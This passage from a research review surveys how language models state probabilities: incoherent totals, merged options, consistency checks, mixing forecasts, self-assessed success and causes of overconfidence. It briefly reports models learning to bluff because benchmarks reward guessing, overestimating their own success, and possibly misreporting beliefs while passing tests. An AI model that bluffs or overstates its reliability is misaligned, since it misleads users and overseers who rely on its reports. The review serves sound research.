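Jev's three probabilities totalled more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items, as support theory predicts for people. Qwen's token probabilities totalled less than 1 on 132 items. The probability of "either Y or Z" was lower than that of "not X", by 5 points for Jev and 6 points for Qwen's token probabilities. Support theory predicts the opposite, which is known as the unpacking effect.

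A pull towards 50% fits part of Jev's behaviour better than support theory does. With w = 0.28, the pull would move an average of 33.3% to 38.0% and one of 66.7% to 62.0%, close to Jev's figures for "X" and "either Y or Z". The pull doesn't explain the 67.4% for "not X". Jev's workings are not public, so we can't tell from the matching averages whether such a pull is the cause.

Qwen's stated probabilities for the three labels totalled about 0.91 on the sentence pairs and 1.22 on the medical questions. The average in the table is close to 1 because these opposite errors offset each other. The same model's total can be too low or too high, depending on the subject and on whether the researcher reads its token probabilities or the probabilities it writes. Qwen had its reasoning switched off, and newer or larger models may behave differently.

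Normalising a model's separate answers, by dividing each by their total, does not necessarily give the distribution the model would have given if it had seen all the options together. Li and colleagues also asked which of the three labels applied and compared the resulting distribution with the separate answers. For Jev, the two differed by 9.1 points per label before normalisation and 9.6 points after it. For Qwen's token probabilities, the difference fell only from 13.1 to 8.5 points. This matters for any system that collects one probability per outcome and then rescales them, including forecasting systems where each specialist sees only one outcome.

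### Merging two options into one

In *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (November 2026), Noh, Hong and Kang studied vision decision models, which take an image and a multiple-choice question and return a probability for each option. They used 1,050 questions with three to six options each, from seven existing tests. They kept each question the same and changed only the list of options. They shuffled the options, joined two of them with "or", divided all of them into groups, removed one, or added one from an unrelated question.

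The probability of a merged option should equal the sum of the probabilities of its parts. In the smallest model, d3-lite, it averaged 11.5 points below that sum across 3,427 merged options. In 31% of cases, the merged option got at least 5 points less than its most likely part, which is impossible for coherent probabilities. One question asked where a guitar was relative to a dog. The model gave 98% to "upper left", the correct answer. When that option was merged into "upper left or bottom right", the model gave the merged option 31% and chose "center".

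A pull towards equal shares can explain some of the loss, because merging two of four options reduces their combined equal share from 1/2 to 1/3. But it can't explain the guitar example, where only two options remained after the merger. A mix of the evidence and equal shares would have given the merged option between 50% and 100%. Noh and colleagues found that the average of the parts' probabilities predicted a merged option's probability better than their sum did. The models seem to have rated the text of the merged option as a whole, so that an unlikely part counted against a likely one.

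Larger models had the same problem. The loss averaged about 9 points for the models with 2.2 to 8.4 billion parameters and 5.4 points for the largest, which had 26 billion. Training d3-lite on the right answers raised its accuracy from 60.8% to 66.6%, but a merged option still lost 12.3 points.

Noh and colleagues compared remedies by measuring the total variation distance between the probabilities on the regrouped list and the original probabilities summed within the same groups. For d3-lite, this distance was 14.8 points. Adjusting the temperature reduced it only to 14.6, and asking a separate yes/no question about each option reduced it to 11.6.

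The paper's own method, CORE, trains the model on the regrouped lists. The target for each original option is 0.7 times the probability the model gave it before this training, plus 0.3 if the option is right. If the model gave A, B and C 60%, 25% and 15% and A is right, the targets are 72%, 17.5% and 10.5%. If a list combines B and C into one option, "B or C", that option's target is 28%. The training moves the model's answers towards these targets on every version of the list.

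CORE reduced the distance to 5.8 points and raised accuracy to 67.1%. The best other training method reached a distance of 9.4 points when it used the same regrouped questions. CORE's improvement was smaller when a slash replaced "or", a wording not included in the training, with the distance falling from 17.9 to 11.7 points. CORE also reduced how often merging options changed a decision made at a 50% threshold, from 18.6% of cases to 7.4%.

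The d3 models calculate their probabilities from their internal state and never write a number. A language model that writes a distribution could check that it gives "A or B" at least as much probability as A, particularly if it reasons first. So the size of the loss may be different for stated probabilities.

### Writing the list

How finely the outcomes are divided can also change the probabilities. As Noh and colleagues point out, software can avoid merged options by listing the parts separately and adding up their probabilities afterwards, but the choice of parts can also bias the total. Suppose the evidence gives a Democrat a 48% chance of winning the 2028 election, and w is 0.3. On a list with one entry for each party, the Democrats get 48.6%. On a list of five Democratic and two Republican candidates, the Democrats get 55% in total, because they have five of the seven equal shares.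 Dividing both sides about equally finely reduces this bias, and comparing the totals for the same event across two different lists would reveal it. The experiments on merged options did not use stated distributions, so how strongly the division affects stated distributions remains uncertain.

The list also needs a catch-all option unless the named outcomes cover every possibility. In Wang and colleagues' test of stated distributions, removing "None of the above" worsened calibration on open questions for both models. But a catch-all merges outcomes without naming them. If models behave like people, they will give it too little probability when it covers many plausible outcomes, so the most likely of these should have their own entries.

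Adding an option can also change the relative probabilities of the existing ones. When Noh and colleagues added an irrelevant option and rescaled the probabilities of the original options to total 100%, d3-lite's distribution over them differed from the original by 5.5 points. Removing an option produced a similar difference of 6.4 points.

Changing the order of the options also moved d3-lite's probabilities by 5.5 points. The shift was 23 to 25 points in three general-purpose vision models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, for which the researchers read the token probabilities of the option letters. Mondal and colleagues also found that token probabilities depend on an option's position and label, even when the text describes the options as equally likely. These results do not establish how much order affects a stated distribution, where the model writes its numbers one after another and the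 last options may get whatever probability is left. Asking several times with the options shuffled and averaging the answers would reduce any effect of order, and the differences between runs would show its size. For d3-lite, averaging two orders nearly halved the effect, from 5.5 to 2.9 points, but barely changed the error on merged options.

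## Forecasts of real events and the decisions that follow

If an event happens after a model's training data end, the model can't have memorised the outcome. With quizzes, memorisation is always a risk because the answers may have been in the training data. A question that required a real forecast from a 2024 model may only test a 2026 model's memory, since the newer model's training data may include the outcome.

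People also act on forecasts, so errors cost money. Suppose a ticket costs 60 cents and pays $1 if a bill passes. If a program buys tickets because a model states a 70% probability that the bill will pass, the expected gain is 10 cents per ticket. If the right probability is 50%, the program loses 10 cents per ticket on average.

### Coherence as an early sign of accuracy

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the coherence of a model's forecasts, which anyone can check before the outcomes are known, predicts their accuracy. It tested models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, some of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models answered 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that software generated from news articles. All the questions were decided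 between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended.

GPT-4o generated the related questions, such as negations or paraphrases of a single question. For rules that involve two events, a language model scored 2,000 possible pairs for relevance, and the researchers kept the best 200 for each rule. This avoided unrelated pairs, such as a company's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest. GPT-4o then wrote the combined questions, including the detailed conditions for deciding them, and a further check rejected sets that lacked the intended logical relationship. The forecasters answered each question in a separate call.

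The researchers measured incoherence by the profit a bettor could guarantee, as Andrews does, but their prices move as the bettor trades. Moving the price of an event from p to p′ earns ln(p′/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. Suppose a model gives 50% to an event and 60% to its complement, which implies 40% for the event. The bettor does best by moving the event's price to 45% and the complement's to 55%. This earns about one cent whether or not the event happens:

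profit = −2 ln(√(0.5 × 0.4) + √(0.5 × 0.6)) = 0.010

The same 10-point error allows a larger profit near 0 or 100%. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by 10 points, but they allow a profit of 5.7 cents. Paleka and colleagues counted a violation only when the profit reached one cent. Gemini's answers of 50% and 55% for the 2028 election would allow a profit of a quarter of a cent, so they would not count as a violation.

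The table shows how closely incoherence tracked the Brier score across forecasters. A positive correlation means that the more coherent forecasters were more accurate.

| Rule | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Complement | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

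Part of this relationship exists because better models are better at both. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the figures for all ten rules. The first set also had only 14 forecasters. Even if they had been independent, a correlation of 0.62 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.87. The very high figure for the first rule is the highest of ten, so some of it is probably luck.

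The results for o1-mini, an early reasoning model, suggest that many violations were ordinary variation between answers. On the forecasting-site questions, it broke the complement rule 58% of the time, but it also gave clearly different answers to two wordings of the same question 56% of the time. The two rates are directly comparable because both tests use the same formula and threshold.

Even if coherent forecasters are more accurate, making a forecaster coherent may not improve its accuracy. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o-mini's forecasts with the prices that the bettor would choose, the forecasts became more coherent on the rules they had corrected for, but not reliably on other rules, and accuracy did not reliably improve. A forecaster can pass the complement, paraphrase and total probability tests just by answering 50% to everything.

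### Four components and one flotation

Some systems divide a forecast among several models. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) examined what happens when software combines the parts. One question, from May 2026, was which sector would produce the year's largest US IPO of an AI startup: infrastructure, model developers, applications or other. Four models each judged one sector in a separate call, with no information about the other three. They gave probabilities of 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71, which add up to 2.50.

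Exactly one sector can win, so the probabilities should total 1, though each might look reasonable alone. This was the worst of 100 such questions, but most of the others also had totals above 1, as support theory predicts when people judge several outcomes separately. Totals were much closer to 1 on familiar questions. For the party of the next US president, three models gave 0.46, 0.53 and 0.02, which total 1.01.

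Two simple repairs make the numbers sum to 1. The first divides each number by the total of 2.50. The second subtracts (2.50 − 1)/4, or 0.375, from each number, which gives the coherent set with the smallest sum of squared changes. The last three columns show the Brier score summed over all four sectors if the sector in that row wins.

| Model | Stated | Divided | Subtracted | Score, stated | Score, divided | Score, subtracted |
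|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.156 | 0.015 | 1.86 | 0.95 | 1.30 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.73 | 0.292 | 0.355 | 1.18 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.67 | 0.268 | 0.295 | 1.30 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.71 | 0.284 | 0.335 | 1.22 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

Subtraction improves the score by 0.56 whichever sector wins. As with an event and its complement, subtraction cannot make the score worse if the outcomes form a partition. Division also improves the score in every row, and does better than subtraction if the first sector wins. Neither repair produces a very informative forecast. Giving each sector 25% would score 0.75 in every case, which is better than both repaired forecasts in the first row and only slightly worse in the other three.

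The two repairs treat unlikely outcomes very differently. Division preserves ratios, so 0.39 remains a little over half of 0.73, while subtraction preserves differences and leaves the first sector with only 1.5%. Subtraction can even reduce an outcome's probability to zero. On the type of winner of the 2026 Nobel Peace Prize, the models gave 0.75, 0.44 and 0.06, a total of 1.25. Subtracting a third of the excess from each would make the last number negative, so the nearest coherent set is about 0.655, 0.345 and 0, whereas division would leave the third type with about 5%. If that type won, the logarithmic score after subtraction would be infinite.

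### Mixing coherent forecasts

The four flotation answers were already too high on average, so the models would probably have been incoherent even on their own. In the main experiment, Kotawala removed each model's own incoherence before combining their answers. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 70B each answered every question eight times, and software moved each model's average answers to the nearest coherent set. The software then took each number in a group from a randomly chosen model. For example, if one model gives 70% for rain and 30% for no rain, and another gives 40% and 60%, taking the rain number from the first and the no-rain number from the second gives a total of 130%.

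The software assembled each of the 469 groups of related questions four times, for a total of 1,876. The partitions came from the prediction market Polymarket, and the other groups came from Paleka and colleagues. The Brier scores below cover the groups with known outcomes.

| Type of group | Share incoherent after mixing | Brier score, mixed | Brier score, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition | 94% | 0.186 | 0.182 |
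| Event and complement | 66% | 0.230 | 0.217 |
| Two events and "either" | 43% | 0.256 | 0.258 |
| Two events and "both" | 33% | 0.219 | 0.211 |

Repair slightly improved three types of group and made the fourth slightly worse, although the decline in the fourth could be chance. Kotawala attributes that decline to recorded outcomes that contradict the logic of the questions, in which case the guarantee would not apply.

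Only the partitions are clearly forecasts, because their events were decided after 30 April 2026, when Kotawala fixed the list of models. The questions in the other three rows were decided by the end of August 2024, so the training data of newer models such as Haiku 4.5 could have included the answers. The accuracy figures for those rows may therefore partly reflect memorized answers.

Disagreement between different models caused much of the incoherence, but not all of it. When Kotawala mixed four runs of Haiku 4.5, between 22% and 60% of the average distance from coherence remained, depending on the type of group. Using stronger models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 with reasoning off, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick) reduced the average distance from 0.118 to 0.072, but 98% of the mixed partitions were still incoherent. For a partition of four outcomes, a distance of 0.072 means the probabilities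 add up to about 14 percentage points above or below 100%.

### What the repair is worth to a bettor

Kotawala then used 1,770 bets with known outcomes to estimate how much a bettor loses by acting on the unrepaired numbers. The bettor divides a stake among the events in proportion to their probabilities, and the payoff is proportional to the amount placed on the event that occurs. Repairing the numbers first raised the logarithm of the payoff by an average of 0.115 per bet, which corresponds to a payoff about 12% larger.

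A bettor who already corrects incoherent probabilities gains little or nothing from Kotawala's method. On the 1,252 bets with exactly one winning event, the gain was 0.168, or about 18%, for the proportional bettor. For bettors using either of two rules that make the probabilities coherent before betting, the gain was 0.006, with a 95% interval from −0.003 to 0.017.

Even the larger figure needs careful interpretation. On a partition, a bettor who divides a stake in proportion to the probabilities has in effect already applied the first repair, which divides each probability by their total. The comparison therefore shows how much better the second repair does than the first. Its advantage on partitions was large, at 0.60 per bet, but very uncertain, with an interval from 0.15 to 1.15. Zeros may explain some of this advantage. Division leaves a zero at zero, whereas the nearest coherent set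 adds a little to every outcome when the total is below 1, and under a logarithmic payoff the loss is extremely heavy when the bettor has staked nothing on the winning outcome.

The distance from coherence can also show which bets need attention. The half of the bets with the smallest distances gained nothing measurable from repair, while the quarter with the largest gained 0.221 each. Part of this difference is expected, since repair doesn't change numbers that are already coherent.

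### Telling the components about the other outcomes

Kotawala tried the obvious remedy of showing each model the full list, using a slightly different group of models and the set of 100 partitions that included the flotation question. These partitions were about future events, so the results measure only coherence.

| Method | Average distance from coherence |
|---|---|
| Each model sees only its own outcome | 0.235 |
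| Each model sees all the outcomes | 0.090 |
| Each model also reads that the probabilities must total 1 | 0.081 |
| GPT-5.5 collects answers from the models and submits the whole forecast | 0.000 |

Showing the list helped a good deal, and on the flotation question the distance fell from 0.74 to 0.12 when the prompt also mentioned the total. But mentioning the total made no statistically significant difference, and 99% of the partitions remained incoherent even when the prompt did so. This is because each model still gives only one number and can't control the total. Even if its own distribution over the whole list is coherent, the other numbers in the final forecast come from models with different distributions.

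The list also made 18 partitions worse, mostly on politics and economics, where the separate answers were already nearly coherent. For the party of California's next governor, the distance rose from 0.10 to 0.26.

In another test, on 20 partitions, the models also received each other's numbers. The average distance fell from 0.519 to 0.298, with 16 partitions improving and three getting worse. Each model revised its answer without access to the others' revisions, which may have limited the benefit. For example, if three models each gave 50%, the other two answers would already add up to 100% for each model. If all three then cut their answers to zero, the total would fall from 150% to 0%.

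Giving the models web search results did not help. The average distance across 30 partitions rose from 0.260 to 0.283. When asked about the world's population in mid-2027, each model found recent United Nations estimates and became fairly confident in its own range, so the total probability reached 2.22.

One model with control over the whole forecast can make it coherent (last row of the table), but this took about seven times as many calls as asking each model once. Software can find the nearest coherent set of probabilities in about a millisecond if someone specifies which outcomes belong together.

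### Asking for the whole forecast at once

Forecasting systems now commonly ask one model for a probability on every option of a multiple-choice question and require a total of 100%. This prevents totals such as 2.50, but no published study appears to have measured the effect of this format alone on the accuracy of forecasts of real events. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' tests on quizzes and from a comparison by Kotawala, which used the logically related questions from Paleka and colleagues:

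| Method | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Separate questions | 0.220 |
| Separate questions, moved to the nearest coherent set | 0.208 |
| Separate questions, rescaled using known outcomes | 0.185 |
| Separate questions, with both corrections | 0.182 |
| All related questions together | 0.153 |

Asking the questions together worked much better than any correction afterwards. This is encouraging for asking for a distribution over options, but the groups contained questions such as "A", "B" and "A and B", not lists of rival options. Kotawala does not describe the joint prompt, so it may have differed from the separate prompts in other ways, and the models may have known some of the outcomes. Among the corrections in the table, rescaling the probabilities to correct general over- or underconfidence improved the score about three times as much as making them coherent, which suggests that incoherence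 was the smaller of the problems a user could fix afterwards.

A direct test would ask one model the same questions about events that haven't been decided yet, using two methods. In the first, the model would give a probability for each option in a separate call, and software would divide each answer by the total. In the second, the model would give the whole distribution in a single call. The model would need to reason in both, and the researchers would have to wait for the outcomes.

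### Whether choices match stated beliefs

A model may also make decisions itself, and then its stated probability matters only if its choices follow from that probability. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this on diagnosis with GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout. They used 200 cases for each task, covering heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. Each model stated the probability that the patient had the condition, and in a separate call chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

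The researchers could not simply check whether a model diagnosed every patient above 50%, because that threshold depends on how bad it considers a missed illness or a false alarm. They used two tests that work without knowing this:

1. Once the stated probability is known, the model's choice should not help predict whether the patient is really ill. Suppose a model gives 30% to a hundred patients and diagnoses twenty of them. If those twenty are ill more often than the other eighty, its choices used information that the 30% left out.
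2. As the stated probability rises, the model should shift towards the choices that make more sense for someone who is ill.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, so the choices always contained some information that the stated probabilities did not. The amount was usually small. Adding the choice to the stated probability reduced the squared error of predictions about the patient by an average of 5% for GPT-5 at high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, 6% for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and 15% for Llama-4 Scout. The reduction was largest for heart disease, at 16%, and only 2% for fever.

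Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models have relevant information that their stated probabilities leave out. Rounding could be a simple reason. If a model writes "30%" for every probability between 25% and 35%, its choices can still distinguish patients near 25% from patients near 35%.

On the second test, choices clearly moved in the right direction in nine combinations and clearly moved in the wrong direction in one, Llama-4 Scout on fever. In the other six, the evidence could not rule out that choices stayed the same between some levels of stated probability. A model could pass both tests without believing what it states if it misreported its beliefs skilfully enough. Models that did well on these tests also did not necessarily do well on a test of total probability.

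### Estimating whether it will succeed

An agent deciding whether to take on a task needs to forecast its own success. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to forecast their success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

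The researchers then attached money to the decision. A model received nine contracts in a row, and could accept or decline each one. An accepted contract paid $1 if the model solved the task and cost $1 if it failed. If p is the chance of success, the expected profit is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so a model that is indifferent to risk should accept whenever p is above 50%. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. Accepting everything would therefore earn nothing on average, and a perfect judge of its own ability would earn 50 cents per contract. A model that states 80% for a task with a true chance of 30% expects to gain 60 cents and actually loses 40.

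The models' decisions were roughly sensible given the chances of success they stated, and the models lost money mainly because they overestimated those chances. This test was fairly lenient, since Barkan and colleagues estimated each model's attitude to risk from the same decisions they were testing. The models also gave their estimates and decisions in the same conversation, which makes it easier for the two to agree than in the diagnosis study.

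Experience helped some models more than others. Each model could see its earlier contracts and their results. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only about half of what it was offered, which raised its profits. GPT-4.1 barely changed and still earned about nothing. All the models remained overconfident after repeated failures. Profits rose mainly when a model became more cautious, and its stated chances fell much less than the share of contracts it accepted. A program that read only the stated chances and applied a fixed 50% threshold would have missed most of this improvement.

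The models' estimates did not reliably become more accurate as they worked on a task either. In another experiment, with 500 longer programming tasks, ten models estimated their chance of success again after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The reasoning models tested, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were no better than the others at predicting their success.

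## Explanations for unreliable stated numbers

A model could state an overconfident number because it habitually writes "95%", fails to consider other answers, stays too close to some default value, or was trained in a way that rewards guessing. Several of these explanations may apply to the same model, but they predict different errors, and some of those predictions fail.

### Numbers as imitated text

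Models learn to write phrases like "I'm 90% sure" from text written by people. People favour round numbers and rarely say they are 37% sure, so a model that imitates them should favour round numbers too, even on an unusual scale. Models do this. GPT-5.2, for example, kept giving multiples of five on a scale from 0 to 73. No published study appears to have traced this preference to training text, so the claim that it comes from people is still an inference from the pattern.

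If models imitate people when they state a probability, the number should also depend on who seems to be speaking. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) tested this on Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o by telling them to answer as an expert, as a layperson, or as someone of a particular race, gender or age. Their stated confidence followed stereotypes about these people, while their accuracy stayed the same.

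Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested base models, which are trained only to predict text. They asked the base versions of their six open models about each option of MMLU questions in turn. For Llama 3.1 70B, the stated percentages had an ECE of 0.173 and a Brier score of 0.141. The token probability of "true" had lower error on both measures, at 0.027 and 0.099, so the model's output layer contained better information than the percentages it wrote.

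The contrast in ECE is even larger for Gemma 3 4B, at 0.456 for stated percentages and 0.021 for token probabilities. But its token probabilities had a Brier score of 0.188, no better than the score from giving every option 25%.

Imitation explains the round values better than it explains the high ones. People may state a confidence mostly when they feel sure, which would make high numbers common in training text, but this is a guess.

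### Committing to one answer

A model usually writes its answer and then its confidence. This procedure doesn't require it to generate other answers, so the confidence may reflect only how plausible that answer looks. If so, making the model generate alternatives before it answers should make its confidence more informative, even on questions where its accuracy doesn't improve.

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested this on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with 270 questions. The model either answered at once or had to fill a fixed budget of reasoning tokens. If it stopped early, software added "Wait" to make it continue. For comparison, they sampled ten short answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the entropy of the groups to measure uncertainty.

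| Questions | Method | Tokens per question | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Stated, no reasoning | 16 | 51% | 0.66 |
| Facts | Stated, 200-token budget | 223 | 53% | 0.84 |
| Facts | Ten sampled answers | 177 | 47% | 0.89 |
| Mathematics | Stated, no reasoning | 15 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | Stated, 200-token budget | 222 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Mathematics | Ten sampled answers | 241 | 25% | 0.86 |

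The factual questions are the better test because reasoning hardly changed accuracy on them, and there it made confidence much more informative. On mathematics, the model also solved far more problems when it reasoned, so the two AUROCs describe different sets of answers.

Podolak and Verma then gave the reasoning text to another model, GPT-4o-mini, and had it estimate how likely each possible final answer was. With the longest reasoning, the uncertainty in these estimates identified DeepSeek's mistakes almost as well (AUROC 0.841) as DeepSeek's own confidence did (0.851). They conclude that DeepSeek has no hidden confidence to report and must write out alternatives to estimate its uncertainty.

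The experiment shows that reasoning helps, but not that it helps because the model considers rival answers. The two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they often differed on which answers were doubtful. The prompt also told DeepSeek to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned, and a repeated "Wait" may itself suggest doubt.

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, tested whether a model's stated confidence depends on its answer. They collected up to 30 different answers to each question and recorded the probability that Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8B gave to every confidence level after each answer. They compared these distributions in pairs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for ones that don't overlap. The divergence was close to 0 for most pairs, which means the confidence distribution changed little from one answer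 to the other.

Their cut-off for calling two distributions similar, 0.1, is generous. If the probability of writing "9" fell from 90% to 50% and the rest went to one other value, the divergence would be only about 0.1. A second test, which replaced the answer with meaningless padding tokens, is more convincing because Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B still mostly stated high confidence.

The stated number may therefore depend more on how answerable the question looks than on how good the answer is. This would explain why a model can give high confidence to several incompatible answers in separate calls. The answer still matters to some extent, since Kim and Kang's models gave much less confidence to obviously unsuitable answers than to plausible wrong ones.

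*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* suggests that answering questions inflates a model's confidence, and proposes asking the model how many of ten questions it could answer, without having it answer them. But the models in the padding test were highly confident with no readable answer in front of them, so answering can't be the only source of overconfidence.

### A pull towards 50%

In *The Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) proposed a theory of human judgment that researchers have since applied to language models. Suppose a person recalls or imagines N cases, counts the number x in which an event occurs, and estimates its probability as x/N. When N is small, the estimate is often extreme. For example, ten imagined rolls of a die contain no 4 about 16% of the time, and the person would then estimate the probability of a 4 as zero.

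The theory assumes that people moderate the count with a prior belief that a wide range of probabilities is possible. Mathematically, this belief acts like β extra cases in which the event occurs and β in which it doesn't:

estimate = (x + β) / (N + 2β)

If the underlying probability is p, the average count is Np, so

mean judgment = (Np + β) / (N + 2β)

For an event and its complement, the two mean judgments add up to

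[(Np + β) + (N(1 − p) + β)] / (N + 2β) = 1

For K outcomes of which exactly one must occur, the values of p total 1, but each judgment adds its own β. Asked about separately, the outcomes total

(N + Kβ) / (N + 2β)

With N = 10 and β = 1, the mean judgment for each face of a die is (10/6 + 1)/12, or 0.222, so the judgments for the six faces add up to 1.33 instead of 1. The prior makes the judgments incoherent but also more accurate. Their expected squared error per face is 0.0127, compared with 0.0139 for the raw count.

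Costello and Watts's theory of misread memories gives the same averages as the sampler if the chance of misreading a memory is β/(N + 2β). The theories differ on how much repeated judgments vary. In the sampler, the variance is Np(1 − p)/(N + 2β)², which is largest when p is 50%. In Costello and Watts's original model, the variance is the same for every event. The answers that Zhu and Griffiths collected from GPT and Llama 2 models varied most near 50%, as the sampler predicts. But any number confined between 0 and 1 has less room to vary near the ends, and Zhu and Griffiths accept that their results don't clearly distinguish between the theories.

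They also suggest why a language model might behave this way. Under certain assumptions, predicting the next word is equivalent to averaging over possible underlying probabilities, weighted by how plausible the prompt makes each one. They concede that one assumption, that the order of the data doesn't matter, may not hold for tokens. A model that writes a number immediately also draws no visible samples, so N would describe how much information the model uses rather than an actual count.

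The theory fits some of the measured incoherence. It predicts that the probabilities of an event and its complement add up to 100% on average, though individual totals can be off. With N = 10 and β = 1, separate judgments of a 50/50 event and its complement would give totals that are off by about 15 points on average, close to the 13.7 points measured for Gemma-2-9b on unfamiliar dice. The newer models in Potash's study gave totals within about 2 points of 100% for two or three possible states. With three states and β = 1, this would require N to be at least 48, which is plausible if the models calculated from the evidence in the prompt.

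Other results are higher than the theory allows. The average total for K outcomes cannot exceed K/2, which is the total when N is 0 and every judgment is 50%. The probabilities for the four sectors in Kotawala's flotation question totalled 2.50, above the limit of 2, though they came from four different models. In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's example about a mufti's term of office, GPT-4.1's ratings of ten rival answers totalled 9.6, above the limit of 5.

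If a model's underlying beliefs about the four options of an MMLU question total 100%, a pull towards 50% cannot raise the ECE of its ratings above 0.5. In the ratings that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues collected, five of the six instruction-tuned models exceeded that limit when they stated percentages in normal chat use, and Gemma 3 4B reached 0.71.

A pull towards a higher default could produce such numbers. If w is the strength of the pull and m is the default, then

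total for K outcomes = 1 + w(Km − 1)

If m were 95% and the pull were at full strength, the stated probabilities of ten answers would total 9.5, and those of an event and its complement would total 1.9. A weaker pull would still take the total for an event and its complement above 1. Asking about many quiz answers and their negations in separate calls would therefore distinguish a high default from a pull towards 50%. The suggestibility that Wang and Stengel-Eskin propose would act much like a high default. They found it was stronger for claims on which the model was less accurate, probably because the model had less information to counter the pull.

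### Rewards for guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models learn to bluff because tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

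They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is above t. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so a guess with a 60% chance of being right loses 3 points on average.

This explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but not why it writes "95%" beside the answer. Right-or-wrong marking ignores the stated number, so the same answer would score just as well with "5%" beside it. Something else must push the numbers up, possibly the reward models that developers use to imitate human preferences during training. According to earlier work that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite, these often give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not they are right.

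If rewards are to blame, models should be worse calibrated after this later training than before it. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues covers both kinds of probability. These are the average ECEs for the six models on MMLU:

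| Version of the model | Token probabilities of the option letters | Stated percentages, each option rated separately |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.062 | 0.393 |
| Instruction-tuned, plain text prompt | 0.193 | 0.548 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat format | 0.220 | 0.608 |

Instruction tuning made both readings worse, and the chat format made them slightly worse still. But the base models' stated percentages were already worse than writing 50% for every option, which would have given an ECE of 0.25. Rewards from later training can't have caused that part of the error. It fits better with the idea that the models are imitating text when they state numbers. Training on text prediction rewards a model for likely wording, and a likely number can still be a wrong estimate.

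### Training as a test of the causes

Training a model on a proper scoring rule rewards it for stating accurate probabilities. If its stated probabilities then separate right from wrong answers much better, even on unfamiliar subjects, the model probably had relevant information that it wasn't using. If they only get lower, the training may have changed only a habit of writing high numbers.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the Brier score directly to the tokens that express confidence. The model answers a question, and software reads the probability qᵢ that it would write each confidence level i from 0 to 100. With y as in the Brier score, the loss is

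loss = Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

Suppose the model would write "90" with probability 0.8 and "50" with probability 0.2. If the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.698. If it is right, the loss is 0.058. Over many questions, the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the confidence level closest to its true chance of being right. The method needs the correct answers but no target confidence for each question.

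They trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on that set and four others:

| Model | ECE on HotpotQA, before and after | Average ECE on the other four sets, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 / 0.041 | 0.226 / 0.125 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 / 0.103 | 0.380 / 0.210 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 / 0.421 | 0.315 / 0.254 |

AUROC also improved, including when models trained on percentages had to use "high", "medium" or "low" instead. In a separate comparison, Seo and colleagues used the method to train Gemma-2-9b on trivia, and its AUROC on MMLU, which was not part of the training, rose from 0.501 to 0.757. Lowering the stated probabilities alone can't produce such a gain. The gain suggests that Gemma had information about its own accuracy and could learn to report it without long reasoning, contrary to what Podolak and Verma concluded about DeepSeek.

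The training by Seo and colleagues targets the link between answer and confidence. It shows the model a right and a wrong answer to the same question, pushes the two confidences apart, and adds a penalty when they don't total 1:

penalty = |1 − (confidence in right answer + confidence in wrong answer)|

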